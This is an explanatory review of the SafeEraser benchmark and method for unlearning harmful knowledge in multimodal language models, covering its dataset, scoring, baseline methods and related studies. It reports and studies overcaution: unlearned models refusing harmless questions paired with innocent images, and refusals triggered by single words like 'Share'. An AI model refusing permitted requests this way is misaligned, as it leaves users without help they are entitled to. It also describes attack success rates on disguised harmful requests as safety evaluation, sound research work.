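# SafeEraser: a benchmark and training method for removing harmful knowledge from multimodal language models

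## What SafeEraser asks a model to forget, and how its dataset is built

SafeEraser consists of a dataset of images and questions, a procedure for scoring models on it, and a training method. It aims to stop models that read both images and text from giving harmful instructions, while they continue to answer everything else. Chen, Deng and colleagues released *SafeEraser* as a preprint in February 2025. It then appeared in the Findings of ACL 2025, a volume of papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting, held in Vienna that July. The nine authors work at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and its Guangzhou campus, Southeast University, and Ant Group, a Chinese technology company.

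A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. SafeEraser builds on LLaVA-v1.5, an open model with a common design. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, a small projection layer converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes the picture and question together and writes an answer. In models built this way, safety training on text does not reliably carry over to requests whose harmful part is in the picture. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) measured this gap on the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*. An automatic judge found harmful content in 16% of the model's answers to a test set of harmful written questions, and in 76% of its answers to attacks that combined text with a picture.

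Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Retraining from scratch without the offending data would be the most thorough method, but it is very expensive, and harmful knowledge is seldom confined to a few documents that could be deleted. Researchers therefore usually train the finished model a little further on examples of what it should no longer produce. They judge success by the model's answers, which can stop revealing the knowledge even if it remains in the parameters. In this literature, "forget" can mean either that the knowledge is gone or that it no longer appears in answers.

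### A passage to forget, not a name

Most earlier unlearning work on MLLMs concerned privacy, where the target is a person and a name or face is enough to identify them. Chen and colleagues argue that harmful knowledge is harder to identify because it usually takes the form of a sentence or a whole passage, such as a sequence of steps. The same steps can be worded in many ways, so no single phrase identifies them.

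Safety unlearning also differs from privacy unlearning in what the model should keep. Little is lost if a model made to forget a private individual can no longer recognise their face, but one that has forgotten how to make a weapon should still recognise a weapon in a photograph, name it and describe the scene around it. Chen and colleagues therefore define safety unlearning as removing harmful knowledge while preserving harmless knowledge and the ability to perceive the images that accompanied the harmful questions.

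SafeEraser also incorrectly claims to be the first work to explore machine unlearning for the safety of MLLMs. Chakraborty and colleagues published such experiments in June 2024, eight months before the SafeEraser preprint, and made a similar claim to priority. They trained two LLaVA models away from harmful answers and towards refusals. One arm of the experiment used only text, and another used pairs of images and questions from FigStep, a collection of pictures that contain typed harmful requests. FigStep has no answers, so the researchers used the outputs of the original LLaVA-1.5-7B as the harmful answers, a method SafeEraser also used later. SafeEraser does not cite this paper, although it cites an earlier paper by three of the same researchers on attacks.

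A narrower claim may still hold: SafeEraser is the first benchmark built for this purpose, with its own images and its own sets of things to forget and to keep. But the 2024 results cast doubt on whether such a dataset is needed. Attacks that had drawn harmful answers 76% of the time did so 28% of the time after unlearning with images and text, and under 8% of the time after unlearning with text alone. Training took 14.7 hours with images and text and 2.2 hours with text alone. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that collecting multimodal data is not worth the effort.

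There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, Chakraborty and colleagues themselves attribute the image-and-text arm's weak results to poor coverage, since FigStep consists entirely of pictures of writing. SafeEraser's photographs are much more varied and cover six kinds of harm. Second, Chakraborty and colleagues checked harmless use with a general test of questions about images, on which the text-only model scored as well as before, but they did not check whether the model would still answer a suspicious-sounding question paired with an innocent picture. SafeEraser ends up focusing most on this problem, and text alone seems a poor way to teach a distinction that depends on the picture. SafeEraser's comparison of methods has no text-only arm, so it doesn't settle the question.

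### The training objective

Chen and colleagues write the task as an optimisation problem over two collections of VQA pairs, a VQA pair being a question about an image together with its answer. The forget set holds harmful images, questions and answers that the model should stop producing. The retain set holds harmless questions and answers that it should still handle afterwards. For an image *I*, a question *Q* and an answer *A*, the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer in turn, given the image, the question and the tokens before it. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-likelihood of the answer, log P(*A* | *I*, *Q*). The aim is then to find new parameters θ̂ that solve

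$$\min_{\hat\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log P_{\hat\theta}(A \mid I, Q)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log P_{\hat\theta}(A \mid I, Q)\big]$$

where each 𝔼 is an average over one of the two sets. In words, make the harmful answers unlikely and keep the harmless ones likely. Suppose a harmful answer has only three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The log-likelihood is about −1.0. If training pushes each probability down to 0.1, it falls to about −6.9, and the objective improves.

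It can also keep improving indefinitely, because a logarithm has no lower limit. A probability of one in a million counts as better than one in a thousand, although in practice the model would produce the answer in neither case. The formula has no term for what the model should write instead, so a polite refusal and gibberish score equally well as long as the old answer has become improbable.

### Building the forget set

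The researchers started with six categories of harm: illegal activity, weapons, violence, hate speech, sex and privacy. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate keywords for each category, then cut each list by hand to ten.

They then gathered pictures for every keyword, some from Google and Bing image searches and the rest from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, using the prompt "A photo of" followed by the keyword. People screened every picture to check that it was sharp, showed the subject prominently, matched the keyword and, ideally, contained no stray text or logos. They also removed near-duplicates and generated pictures with distorted figures or meaningless objects.

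The dataset has six harmful categories with 10 keywords each and 40 images per keyword, for a total of 2,400 harmful images. Another 600 harmless images bring the total to 3,000, of which 1,807 are real and 1,193 synthetic. Four of the harmful categories have 200 real and 200 synthetic images each. Privacy has 168 real and 232 synthetic images, and the category on sex has 360 real and 40 synthetic.

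The researchers first wrote a small set of questions by hand for each category. They then had GPT-4o reword them, five versions of a sentence at a time, with instructions to keep the meaning, and people checked that it had. The added variety was meant to stop the model from simply memorising a few strings during training. The questions mostly refer to "the object" or "the activity" in the picture without naming it, so the image is needed to identify it.

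Chen and colleagues say they include only cases without "visual safety information leakage", where the text of a question gives away what is harmful in the picture, so that a model can refuse without looking at the image. The sample questions in their appendix do not fit this restriction well. About fifteen of the seventeen indicate harm in their wording, by mentioning counterfeiting or covert filming, calling the picture a violation of privacy, or asking for remarks that would hurt the people in it. These samples may not represent the whole dataset, though Chen and colleagues chose them as examples.

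Chen and colleagues generated the answers by giving each image and question to LLaVA-v1.5-7B. They kept an answer if it was explicitly harmful, fitted both the image and the question, set out the harmful content in full, and read fluently. The finished forget set has 9,600 VQA pairs, four for each harmful image. They used one part for training and held back another to test whether the forgetting extends to pairs the model has not seen.

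### Why use the model's own answers

The alternative is to invent the knowledge, as Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) did for privacy in MLLMU-Bench. This benchmark contains 500 profiles of fictitious people and 153 of real celebrities, each with more than 14 questions and answers. Because no model has read about the fictitious people, an experimenter must teach it the invented facts before trying to remove them. The experimenter therefore knows exactly what was added, and can compare the result with a copy of the model that was never trained on those facts. However, facts taught in a short, recent burst of training may be easier to remove than knowledge that a model picked up from thousands of scattered pages.

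SafeEraser does not first teach the model the knowledge it will later be asked to forget. If LLaVA has written an answer, it already had the knowledge in it, and it probably gives that answer a fairly high probability, which unlearning can then lower. The experiment is therefore closer to the situation of a developer whose finished model misbehaves.

The drawback is that nobody has a version of LLaVA that never learned the harmful material to use for comparison. The harmful answers also all come from one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-v1.5. Chen and colleagues run their experiments on the 13-billion-parameter version too, and for that model the forget set contains another model's words. Other model families would presumably need their own forget sets, or would have to unlearn sentences they might never have written.

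GPT-4o, acting as judge, found harmful content in only 64.1% of the answers that the vanilla 7B model (the model before unlearning) gave when asked the training questions again, and refusals in 10.3%. If people had kept only explicitly harmful answers when building the dataset, one would expect nearly all of the new answers to be harmful too. Some of the gap may come from randomness in how the model samples its words, or from GPT-4o applying a different standard from the human screeners. But if the screening was loose, part of the forget set consists of acceptable answers, and unlearning teaches the model to avoid those as well. Chen and colleagues do not discuss the gap.

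### What the model should keep

The retain set also has 9,600 pairs, made up of concept-level and image-level questions. Concept-level questions are harmless questions about the keyword itself. For a weapon, they might cover its history or the law on owning it. Image-level questions are about what is visible in the forget set's images, such as the number of people or what is in the background. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of questions, and the vanilla model supplied the reference answers. People then removed answers that were unsafe or irrelevant, as well as image-level answers that misdescribed the picture.

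The reference answers in the retain set come from the vanilla model, so good behaviour on this set means answering as the model did before unlearning. This suits unlearning, which aims to remove certain knowledge without changing the model's other behaviour. However, any LLaVA mistakes that the screeners missed became part of the standard.

The remaining 9,600 of the 28,800 pairs form what Chen and colleagues call the prompt decouple set. According to the abstract in the conference proceedings, the code and data will be released "upon acceptance", and the third version of the preprint lists a GitHub repository for them, yuu250/SafeEraser.

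### Over-forgetting

The prompt decouple set addresses over-forgetting, a side effect of unlearning that the other two sets cannot prevent. Chen and colleagues use the term for when a model no longer gives a normal answer to a question from the forget set, even when the image shown with it is harmless. In their example, someone shows a model a picture and asks how the item in it is made. The question is harmful if the picture shows a weapon, but the model should answer it if the picture shows a canoe. After unlearning, the model often fails to answer in both cases.

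During unlearning, the question about how an item is made appears repeatedly, in a handful of rewordings, and only with harmful pictures. The wording alone is then enough to predict that the old answer will be penalised, so training doesn't push the model to use the picture. The retain set does not correct this, since its questions are worded differently. A model could do perfectly on both sets and still respond to the question about the canoe as if the picture showed a weapon.

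To build the third set, the researchers found a safe counterpart for each harmful keyword, used these new keywords to collect the 600 harmless images, and screened the images by hand. They then paired the images with questions from the forget set, about sixteen per image if spread evenly, and had the vanilla model answer. The model therefore sees the same questions as in the forget set, but with different images and normal answers. The Prompt Decouple loss, which SafeEraser adds to training, uses these pairs, and the Safe Answer Refusal Rate measures how often a model refuses to answer questions paired with harmless images in this way.

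The logic is sound for the canoe, but it fails when the harm is in the words, because changing the picture does not remove it. One example in the appendix pairs a photograph of a woman running beside a lake with a request for offensive comments about a group of people. The reference answer is a short lesson on composition and lighting, which would fit another question in the appendix about making an artwork on a similar theme, so the mismatch may just be a mistake in preparing the figure. Even so, the definition above would count a model as over-forgetting if it refused to write offensive comments about the runner, although refusing would be good behavior.

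## How forgetting, lost ability and wrongful refusal are scored

Counting harmful answers is not enough to judge unlearning, because a model that answers every question with gibberish gives no harmful instructions. Chen and colleagues use six scores, each from 0 to 100. Two measure forgetting, and the other four measure whether the model can still do what it should.

| Score | Test questions | What it measures | Best value |
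|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Harmful questions with harmful images | Share of answers with harmful content | 0 |
| Refusal rate (RR) | Harmful questions with harmful images | Share of answers that open with a refusal | 100 |
| ROUGE-L | Retain set | Overlap in wording with the vanilla model's answer | 100 |
| GPT-Eval | Retain set | Factual agreement with the vanilla model's answer | 100 |
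| Specificity | Standard image-question benchmarks | General ability | The vanilla model's score or higher (64.4 for the 7B model) |
| Safe Answer Refusal Rate (SARR) | Forget-set questions with harmless images | Share of questions that get no normal answer | 0 |

### Harmful answers and refusals

Chen and colleagues compute ASR and RR on both training examples (Efficacy) and held-out examples (Generality). The training and held-out questions are rewordings of the same small handwritten set, so a good Generality score shows that forgetting extends to similar requests. It is weaker evidence that forgetting extends to requests phrased completely differently.

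The model answers each harmful question three times, and the researchers average the results. It picks its words partly at random, at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. Chen and colleagues chose this temperature because earlier work on FigStep found that higher temperatures can produce more harmful answers. The average shows how often the model gives a harmful answer, but an attacker needs only one. If each answer has a 10% chance of being harmful, the average will be about 10%, while someone who asks three times has a 27% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

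GPT-4o judges the answers. For ASR, it receives a description of unsafe content in the relevant category, an example of an unsafe answer, an example of a safe one, and the answer to be judged. The printed prompts have no slot for the question or the picture. This hardly matters for bomb-making instructions, which are recognisable by themselves, but it matters more for privacy, where the example of an unsafe answer is the opening of a description in which a man looks at his phone while a woman stands behind him. The example breaks off there, and a judge that follows it closely could mark ordinary descriptions as unsafe. The vanilla 7B model has its highest ASR on training questions in the privacy category, at 78.3%, though the prompt may not be the reason.

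To score RR, GPT-4o checks only whether an answer starts in a tone of refusal, for example with "I apologize". An answer that apologises and then explains the procedure would count towards both RR and ASR. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods and benchmarks, credits RR to SafeEraser but defines it as the share of answers that contain refusal content anywhere. Figures under the two definitions may differ.

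Many answers are neither harmful nor refusals. On the hate speech training questions, GPT-4o labeled 44.5% of the vanilla 7B model's answers as harmful and 3.9% as refusals, so at least 51.6% were neither. This group would include harmless descriptions of the picture as well as strings of repeated words. A model can therefore score 0 on both ASR and RR whether it answers sensibly or can no longer form a sentence.

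Three computer vision experts also reviewed answers by hand, and Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o's judgements matched the experts' in quality. The paper's appendix doesn't give the rate of agreement or the number of answers reviewed. The comparison covers only ASR and RR, so it doesn't support GPT-4o's judgements on the other scores.

### Ability compared with the original model

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the two texts. Suppose the vanilla model wrote "The man is wearing a red hat". The answer "The man has a red hat" shares five words with it and scores about 77 in the usual version of the measure. "The man is wearing a blue hat" shares six and scores about 86, although it gets the colour wrong.

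GPT-Eval is meant to catch such differences in meaning. GPT-4o receives the question, the vanilla model's answer (labelled as correct) and the new answer, and scores the factual agreement between the two answers from 0 to 1. The prompt describes the questions as about "fictitious entities", which SafeEraser does not contain, so the wording may come from a benchmark of invented people. The prompt also instructs GPT-4o to treat anything in the new answer that is missing from the vanilla model's answer as a hallucination, so a model can lose points for correctly mentioning an extra detail in the picture.

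Both scores measure how closely a model's answers match those the vanilla model gave before unlearning. The paper doesn't report how the vanilla model itself scores when it answers the questions a second time. Its wording would probably change, which would put it below 100 on ROUGE-L. Several of the unlearned models score around 60, and without that baseline readers can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to unlearning.

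Chen and colleagues describe specificity as the average score over seven benchmarks. It does not depend on the vanilla model's answers. They run one of the benchmarks, MMBench, in both English and Chinese. The others include GQA, which tests reasoning about the objects in a scene; VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people; ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions; and POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. Because POPE's answers are yes or no, a badly damaged model can still score about 50 by chance, which raises the average.

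The published Specificity averages do not match the benchmark scores. For the vanilla 7B model, the eight scores are 61.3, 49.6, 67.8, 57.8, 85.4, 27.5, 64.2 and 58.9. Their mean is 59.1, but the reported Specificity is 64.4. Leaving out the Chinese test and MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions, gives almost exactly the reported figure, but doing the same for other models does not. Chen and colleagues write that adding their new loss to KL minimization, one of the standard methods, raises the 7B model's Specificity by 10.6 points. The mean rises by 28.0 points across the six remaining benchmarks and by 25.1 across all eight.

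The forgetting scores have smaller discrepancies. The vanilla 7B model's ASR on training questions averages 65.5% over the six categories, compared with 64.1% in the main results. The 7B and 13B vanilla models also have identical held-out scores in two categories, with an ASR of 73.3% and an RR of 15.9% for privacy, and 75.6% and 5.7% for sex. Two models of different sizes are unlikely to match to a tenth of a point on all four figures, so this looks like a copying error. Scores on single benchmarks are safer to quote than the Specificity column, which depends on an unexplained average.

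### What the Safe Answer Refusal Rate counts

SARR measures over-forgetting, the problem in the canoe example. It is the share of responses that GPT-4o judges not to be "a normal and meaningful answer". The prompt counts both refusals and meaningless output, such as the same word repeated over and over, as abnormal. This test is broader than the score's name, which refers to refusal, and Chen and colleagues' definition of over-forgetting, which mentions "refusal responses".

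A model that produces only gibberish therefore gets an RR of 0 and a SARR of 100, as the 7B model did after gradient ascent, the simplest of the standard methods. A model that refuses everything also gets a SARR of 100, but its RR is 100 too. It makes sense for SARR to count both failures together from the user's point of view, since neither model explains how to build the canoe. For a developer they are different problems, because the refusing model treats harmless questions as harmful, while the gibberish model has lost the ability to respond to certain questions at all. RR helps to tell them apart, but only indirectly, because it is measured on questions shown with harmful pictures.

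Later work has caused some confusion about this score. *SineProject* (Garg, Saratchandran and Lucey, 2025), which tests a new unlearning method on SafeEraser, states that the benchmark reported a SARR of "over 100%" for some methods. SARR is a share, so it cannot exceed 100%, and the highest value in SafeEraser's results is 100.0%. The supplement to the conference version (Garg et al., 2026) describes SARR as comparing answers with 127 refusal patterns, not as a judgement by GPT-4o. Babbling would not count as refusal under that method. Yet the paper's own results include a model with an RR of 0 and a SARR of 100, which fits the GPT-4o prompt much better.

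### Is a SARR of zero the right target?

SARR can count good behaviour as failure, as when a model refuses to write offensive comments about the runner or to explain how to sell organs, the subject of another sample question. It can also miss bad behaviour, because the printed SARR prompt, like the ones for ASR, includes only the model's response. GPT-4o has to judge whether the response is relevant without seeing the question or the picture. If a model responded to a harmless photograph of a group of people with fluent insults about them, GPT-4o might well accept the response as normal, and ASR would not count it because ASR covers only harmful pictures. GPT-4o could also accept a confident description of the wrong object.

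In a human evaluation by Garg and colleagues, 87.3% of the refusals by baseline models were inappropriate responses to harmless queries. This suggests that most refusals in such a test are errors, though a minority may be justified. The figure may not apply to SafeEraser, because their description of the dataset does not match the published version. They describe 14,400 pairs to forget and 14,400 to keep, including text-only questions and image captioning, whereas SafeEraser has three sets of 9,600 pairs, and every pair includes an image.

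The vanilla models' SARR is also suspicious. It is 0.0 for both model sizes in all six categories, which would mean that neither model ever refused or gave a meaningless answer. Yet the same models refused roughly a tenth of the harmful questions, many of which sound harmful whatever picture comes with them. The zeros more likely follow from how Chen and colleagues built the test. The vanilla model wrote the reference answers for these pairs, and if people removed the refusals, no failures would be left to count. But if the 7B model wrote all the answers, as it did for the forget set, this would not explain the 13B model's zero, so the researchers may have assumed a starting point of zero. The true starting point matters because SARR is supposed to measure damage from unlearning. If a vanilla model already failed on 5% of the pairs, a SARR of 30 after unlearning would mean a rise of 25 points.

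The model may also have seen the test pairs before. The Prompt Decouple (PD) loss trains on the same kind of pair that SARR tests, and Chen and colleagues do not clearly state whether they kept the test pairs out of this training. Allowing for rounding, every category's SARR is a multiple of 0.25 points, which suggests that the test uses 400 pairs per category, with one answer each. The prompt decouple set has about 1,600 pairs per category, so the researchers may have held back a quarter of them for testing, but they could equally have drawn the 400 from the training pairs.

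Even a held-out quarter might be an easy test. Each harmless image appears in many pairs, so unless the researchers held back whole images, the model would have seen nearly every test image during training, with a similar question and a normal answer. It could then do well by recognising those images, without learning to tell harmful objects from harmless ones in general. A stricter test would use harmless objects that appear nowhere in the prompt decouple set.

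## Four standard unlearning methods and what they did to the model

Chen and colleagues tested four existing unlearning methods on SafeEraser before adding their own loss. Gradient ascent (GA), gradient difference (GD) and KL minimization (KL) make the harmful answers less likely, while preference optimization (PO) trains the model to refuse. All four nearly eliminated harmful answers but also left the model unable to answer the same questions about harmless pictures.

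### What each method trains the model to do

All four build on the loss used in ordinary training. For an example *x*, consisting of an image, a question and an answer, the loss ℓ(*x*, θ̂) is the log-likelihood of the answer with its sign reversed. It is small when the model, with its current parameters θ̂, gives the answer a high probability. The average over a dataset *D* of |*D*| examples is

$$\mathcal{L}(D,\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ell(x,\hat\theta)$$

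Ordinary training lowers this average. GA raises it on the forget set, *D*<sub>F</sub>, and does nothing else:

$$\max_{\hat\theta}\;\mathcal{L}(D_F,\hat\theta)$$

Because GA runs training backwards, it pushes hardest against answers that the model has already stopped giving. A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the token in the training answer has probability *p*, each training step pushes on its score with a strength of 1 − *p*. In ordinary training, *p* rises and the push fades, from 0.5 at *p* = 0.5 to 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. Under GA, *p* falls, so the push grows towards its maximum of 1. Because all answers depend on the same parameters, this can damage the rest of the model's behaviour.

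GD adds ordinary training on the retain set, *D*<sub>R</sub>:

$$\min_{\hat\theta}\;-\mathcal{L}(D_F,\hat\theta)+\mathcal{L}(D_R,\hat\theta)$$

Chen and colleagues use this same objective to define the task. Its two terms are unbalanced because the loss on the retain set cannot fall below zero, while the loss on the forget set has no upper limit.

KL keeps the first term but protects harmless behaviour by comparing the model with its original version:

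$$\min_{\hat\theta}\;-\mathcal{L}(D_F,\hat\theta)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(M_{\theta}(s_{\le i})\,\|\,M_{\hat\theta}(s_{\le i})\big)\Big]$$

Here 𝔼 is again an average over the retain set, *s* is an example from that set, *n* is its length in tokens, and *s*<sub>≤i</sub> is its first *i* tokens. *M*<sub>θ</sub> gives the vanilla model's probabilities for the next token, and *M*<sub>θ̂</sub> gives those of the model in training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and is zero when they are identical. If the vanilla model gives "red" a probability of 0.7 and "blue" 0.3, while the model in training gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18. GD trains the model only on the recorded answer, while KL also trains it to match the vanilla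 model's probabilities for the alternatives.

GA, GD and KL give the model nothing to write in place of a harmful answer. PO does:

$$\min_{\hat\theta}\;\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{refusal}},\hat\theta)+\mathcal{L}(D_R,\hat\theta)$$

To make *D*<sub>refusal</sub>, the researchers kept the forget set's images and questions but replaced each harmful answer with a refusal picked at random from a list. The printed examples are all polite apologies that mention possible harm. This version of PO is ordinary training on refusals and harmless answers, and despite its name, it does not compare preferred answers with rejected ones. Neither term of the loss can fall below zero, and the harmful answers do not appear in it.

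### Results on LLaVA-v1.5

Chen and colleagues trained the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-v1.5 with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> and a batch size of 1, so the model's parameters changed after every example. Training ran for seven epochs (passes through the data) on two H20 graphics processors.

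The table gives results for the 7B model. It uses ScienceQA, the collection of school science questions, as the measure of general ability because the paper's Specificity averages are unreliable.

| Method | ASR, training questions | ASR, held-out questions | RR, training questions | GPT-Eval | ScienceQA | SARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 64.1 | 64.5 | 10.3 | – | 67.8 | 0.0 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
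| GD | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| KL | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 78.6 | 23.2 | 100.0 |
| PO | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 85.4 | 67.7 | 100.0 |

Only PO taught the model to refuse. After GA, GD and KL, the model gave what Chen and colleagues call "meaningless answers" to harmful questions. GA also destroyed almost all of the model's other abilities, including its ability to answer questions in the retain set. Most methods brought ASR on held-out questions close to zero within two epochs, leaving few harmful answers to remove in the remaining five epochs, although scores on the retain set continued to improve.

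After unlearning with GD, a model can score well on the retain set and still fail other tests. The 7B model scored 85.0 on GPT-Eval on the retain set, but 0.0 on ScienceQA and the English version of MMBench. Random guessing would score well above zero on these multiple-choice tests, so the model was probably not giving usable choices. On MM-Vet, which asks open-ended questions, its score fell only from 27.5 to 21.3. The reason may be that the retain set contains mostly full-sentence answers, so training on it protected the model's ability to give those but not its ability to answer with a single word or letter.

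KL did less damage to the 13B model. Its score on GQA, the test of reasoning about scenes, fell only from 62.6 to 61.2. But its ScienceQA score fell from 71.6 to 30.0, and its SARR was still 100.0. SARR was also 100.0 with GA and PO, and 98.6 with GD.

Nearly all of the few harmful answers that remained after GD and KL were hate speech. On training questions in that category, the 7B model's ASR fell from 44.5% to 16.3% after GD and 16.2% after KL, while in the other five categories it ended at 0.2% or lower. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. After GD, the model's SARR for hate speech was also 100%, so it still made some hateful remarks about the harmful pictures but gave no normal answers about the harmless ones.

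### Damage that standard benchmarks miss

PO is the most revealing case because its damage barely shows on the usual benchmarks. The 7B model's score fell from 67.8 to 67.7 on ScienceQA, from 61.3 to 60.5 on GQA, and from 85.4 to 85.2 on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture. Yet the model never gave a normal answer to forget-set questions paired with harmless images, a kind of question those benchmarks don't include. Someone who asked it how to make the canoe would get an apology about harmful information.

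MM-Vet is an exception that does not show in the averages. PO lowered the 7B model's score from 27.5 to 21.0 and the 13B model's from 30.4 to 18.5. The 13B model scored lower with PO than with GD (23.9) or KL (21.4), which did far more damage elsewhere. The model may have started refusing some ordinary open-ended questions, which resemble the forget set more than multiple-choice questions do. The published scores cannot confirm this, but it is worth checking when using PO.

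*ASRU*, a paper on another unlearning method from the machine learning conference ICML, criticises evaluations that measure how much a model's output has changed but neglect its quality. It warns that this can lead to hallucinations or rigid refusals. PO's apology to someone asking about a canoe is one such refusal.

### Did the model forget the knowledge or the questions?

Every method scored about as well on held-out questions as on training questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the methods generalise strongly, "effectively forgetting harmful knowledge". But the held-out questions are only rewordings of the training questions, so a model that had learned to react only to their wording would get the same scores. For example, one sample question asks for "harmful remarks" about the people in a picture, and another asks for "damaging comments". A model that reacts to one phrase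 will probably react to the other, whatever the picture shows.

A model could lose the knowledge of how to make weapons, or it could learn to refuse whenever someone asks for the steps to make the object in a picture. Either way, its ASR would be near zero on both training and held-out weapons questions. Only the harmless images distinguish the two cases, because a model that had lost only the weapons knowledge could still explain how to make a canoe. PO's SARR of 100 suggests that its model was much closer to the second case, although Chen and colleagues did not test which parts of a question trigger the refusals. The evidence is weaker for GD and KL, whose general damage could account for some of the failures, and GA provides no evidence either way because the model failed at everything.

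Chen and colleagues come close to the same view when they introduce over-forgetting. They write that the model "has not truly forgotten harmful knowledge" and has instead forgotten the prompts, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion about generalisation.

Some of Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the model was not reacting only to familiar wording. They disguised harmful requests in four ways, some of which changed the wording a great deal, and the 7B model's ASR stayed between 3.3% and 4.9% after GD and KL. However, these are two of the methods that badly damaged the model, and a model that often produces gibberish will give few harmful answers to any request. Chen and colleagues report no such figures for PO or the vanilla model. A better test would use new harmful questions from people who had never seen the originals, on a model that still works normally.

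Later datasets may have the same problem. In *On the Role of Vision and Language in Harmful Response Generation*, LLaVA-1.5-7B answers questions about synthetic images of harmful activities. The sample questions ask for the steps or equipment needed for "the activity in the image", wording that would also fit a harmless image, such as one of someone baking bread.

### Evidence from refusal training

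*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports experimental evidence of a similar shortcut. Its lead author, Yiwei Chen of Michigan State University, is not one of SafeEraser's authors. The researchers studied LLaVA-v1.5 models trained to refuse harmful questions from VLGuard, a safety dataset of images and instructions. In VLGuard, "what" appears in more than 80% of the harmless questions, while "share" appears only in harmful ones. One trained 7B model refused 4.5% of harmless questions as written, but 91.8% after the researchers reworded them to begin with "Share". The original model refused 0.4% in both cases. Hiding the word "Share" from the trained model made refusal less likely, which is good evidence that the word itself was responsible.

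This training has essentially the same form as PO, pairing harmful questions with refusals and harmless ones with normal answers. The cue in SafeEraser is stronger than a single word, because under PO whole questions appear only with refusals. Although the VLGuard result comes from different data, it therefore makes the wording explanation more plausible for SafeEraser.

Chen, Yao and colleagues propose unlearning as the remedy, and tested two methods that SafeEraser does not include. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal response to harmful material towards a random direction. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the harmful material, as GA does, but with a push that fades. Its loss for an example *x* is

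$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\hat\theta}(x)}{\pi_{\theta}(x)}\right)$$

where π<sub>θ̂</sub>(*x*) and π<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) are the probabilities under the new and original models, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), and β is a positive setting. If *r* is the ratio of the two probabilities, NPO's push is 2*r*<sup>β</sup>/(1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>) times as strong as GA's. With β = 1, it begins at the same strength and drops to about 2% of it once the material is a hundred times less likely.

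NPO and RMU left the 7B model largely intact. Its ScienceQA score fell from 69.5 to 68.0 with NPO and 67.7 with RMU, and it refused 11.7% and 7.6% of harmless questions beginning with "Share", respectively. Its attack success rate (ASR) on the original harmful questions fell from 64.3% to 2.5% with NPO and 1.3% with RMU. But 94% of the RMU model's responses to harmful questions were irrelevant, and only 5% were refusals. The NPO model's responses were about half irrelevant and half refusals. A user who asks a harmful question may therefore get an unrelated reply with no explanation.

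*Safety Mirage* attributes the improvement to the absence of refusal labels, which leaves nothing for particular words to become associated with. SafeEraser's results don't support that as a general explanation. GA, GD and KL also use no refusals, yet their SARR was at least 98.6 on both model sizes, so a question can evidently become associated with gibberish as well as with an apology. NPO's push away from harmful answers weakens during training, and that may have mattered more. The test may also have mattered, since *Safety Mirage* did not reuse the harmful questions with new pictures as its harmless questions. Neither paper tests NPO or RMU on that harder case.

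### Which part of the model to train

Chen and colleagues do not say which parts of LLaVA they fitted with LoRA matrices, so we cannot tell from their results whether it is better to change the image encoder, the projection layer or the language model. For harmful instructions, evidence from other work favours changing the language model. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the text-only unlearning that worked well in 2024 as operating only on the language model.

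Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, compared unlearning with text and unlearning with images on LLaVA-1.5 and two models that combine images and text differently. Their loss combines ideas from several of SafeEraser's baselines: gradient ascent on harmful answers, training towards a refusal, and a KL term on normal inputs. Unlearning with text left an ASR of 0.4% on harmful images, but unlearning with images left an ASR of 13.9% on harmful text. The results depended heavily on how a model combines images and text. *VLA-Forget* (2026) compared training different parts of OpenVLA-7B, a robot-control model. Training only the language model gave a forgetting score of 90, compared with 85 for the image encoder and 82 for the projection layer. Training all three gave 93.

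Other researchers change the model's visual components. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) argues that the image encoder and projection layer identify what is in a picture, while the language model retrieves facts about it. On this view, disrupting identification is enough to erase visual knowledge and leaves most of the model's textual knowledge intact. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also changes the image encoder, and warns that updates centred on the language model lead to superficial forgetting and answers that do not match the picture.

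Much of this disagreement comes from different goals. To stop a model from recognising a person or an object, it makes sense to change the image encoder. SafeEraser, however, requires the model to still recognise a weapon. An encoder that could no longer identify weapons would fail that requirement, and anyone who named the weapon in text could still get the harmful instructions. The language model is therefore the more sensible target, but Balaji and colleagues suspect that unlearning based on gradient ascent mainly changes when a model refuses and leaves the harmful knowledge in place.

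## The Prompt Decouple loss and how far it reduces over-forgetting

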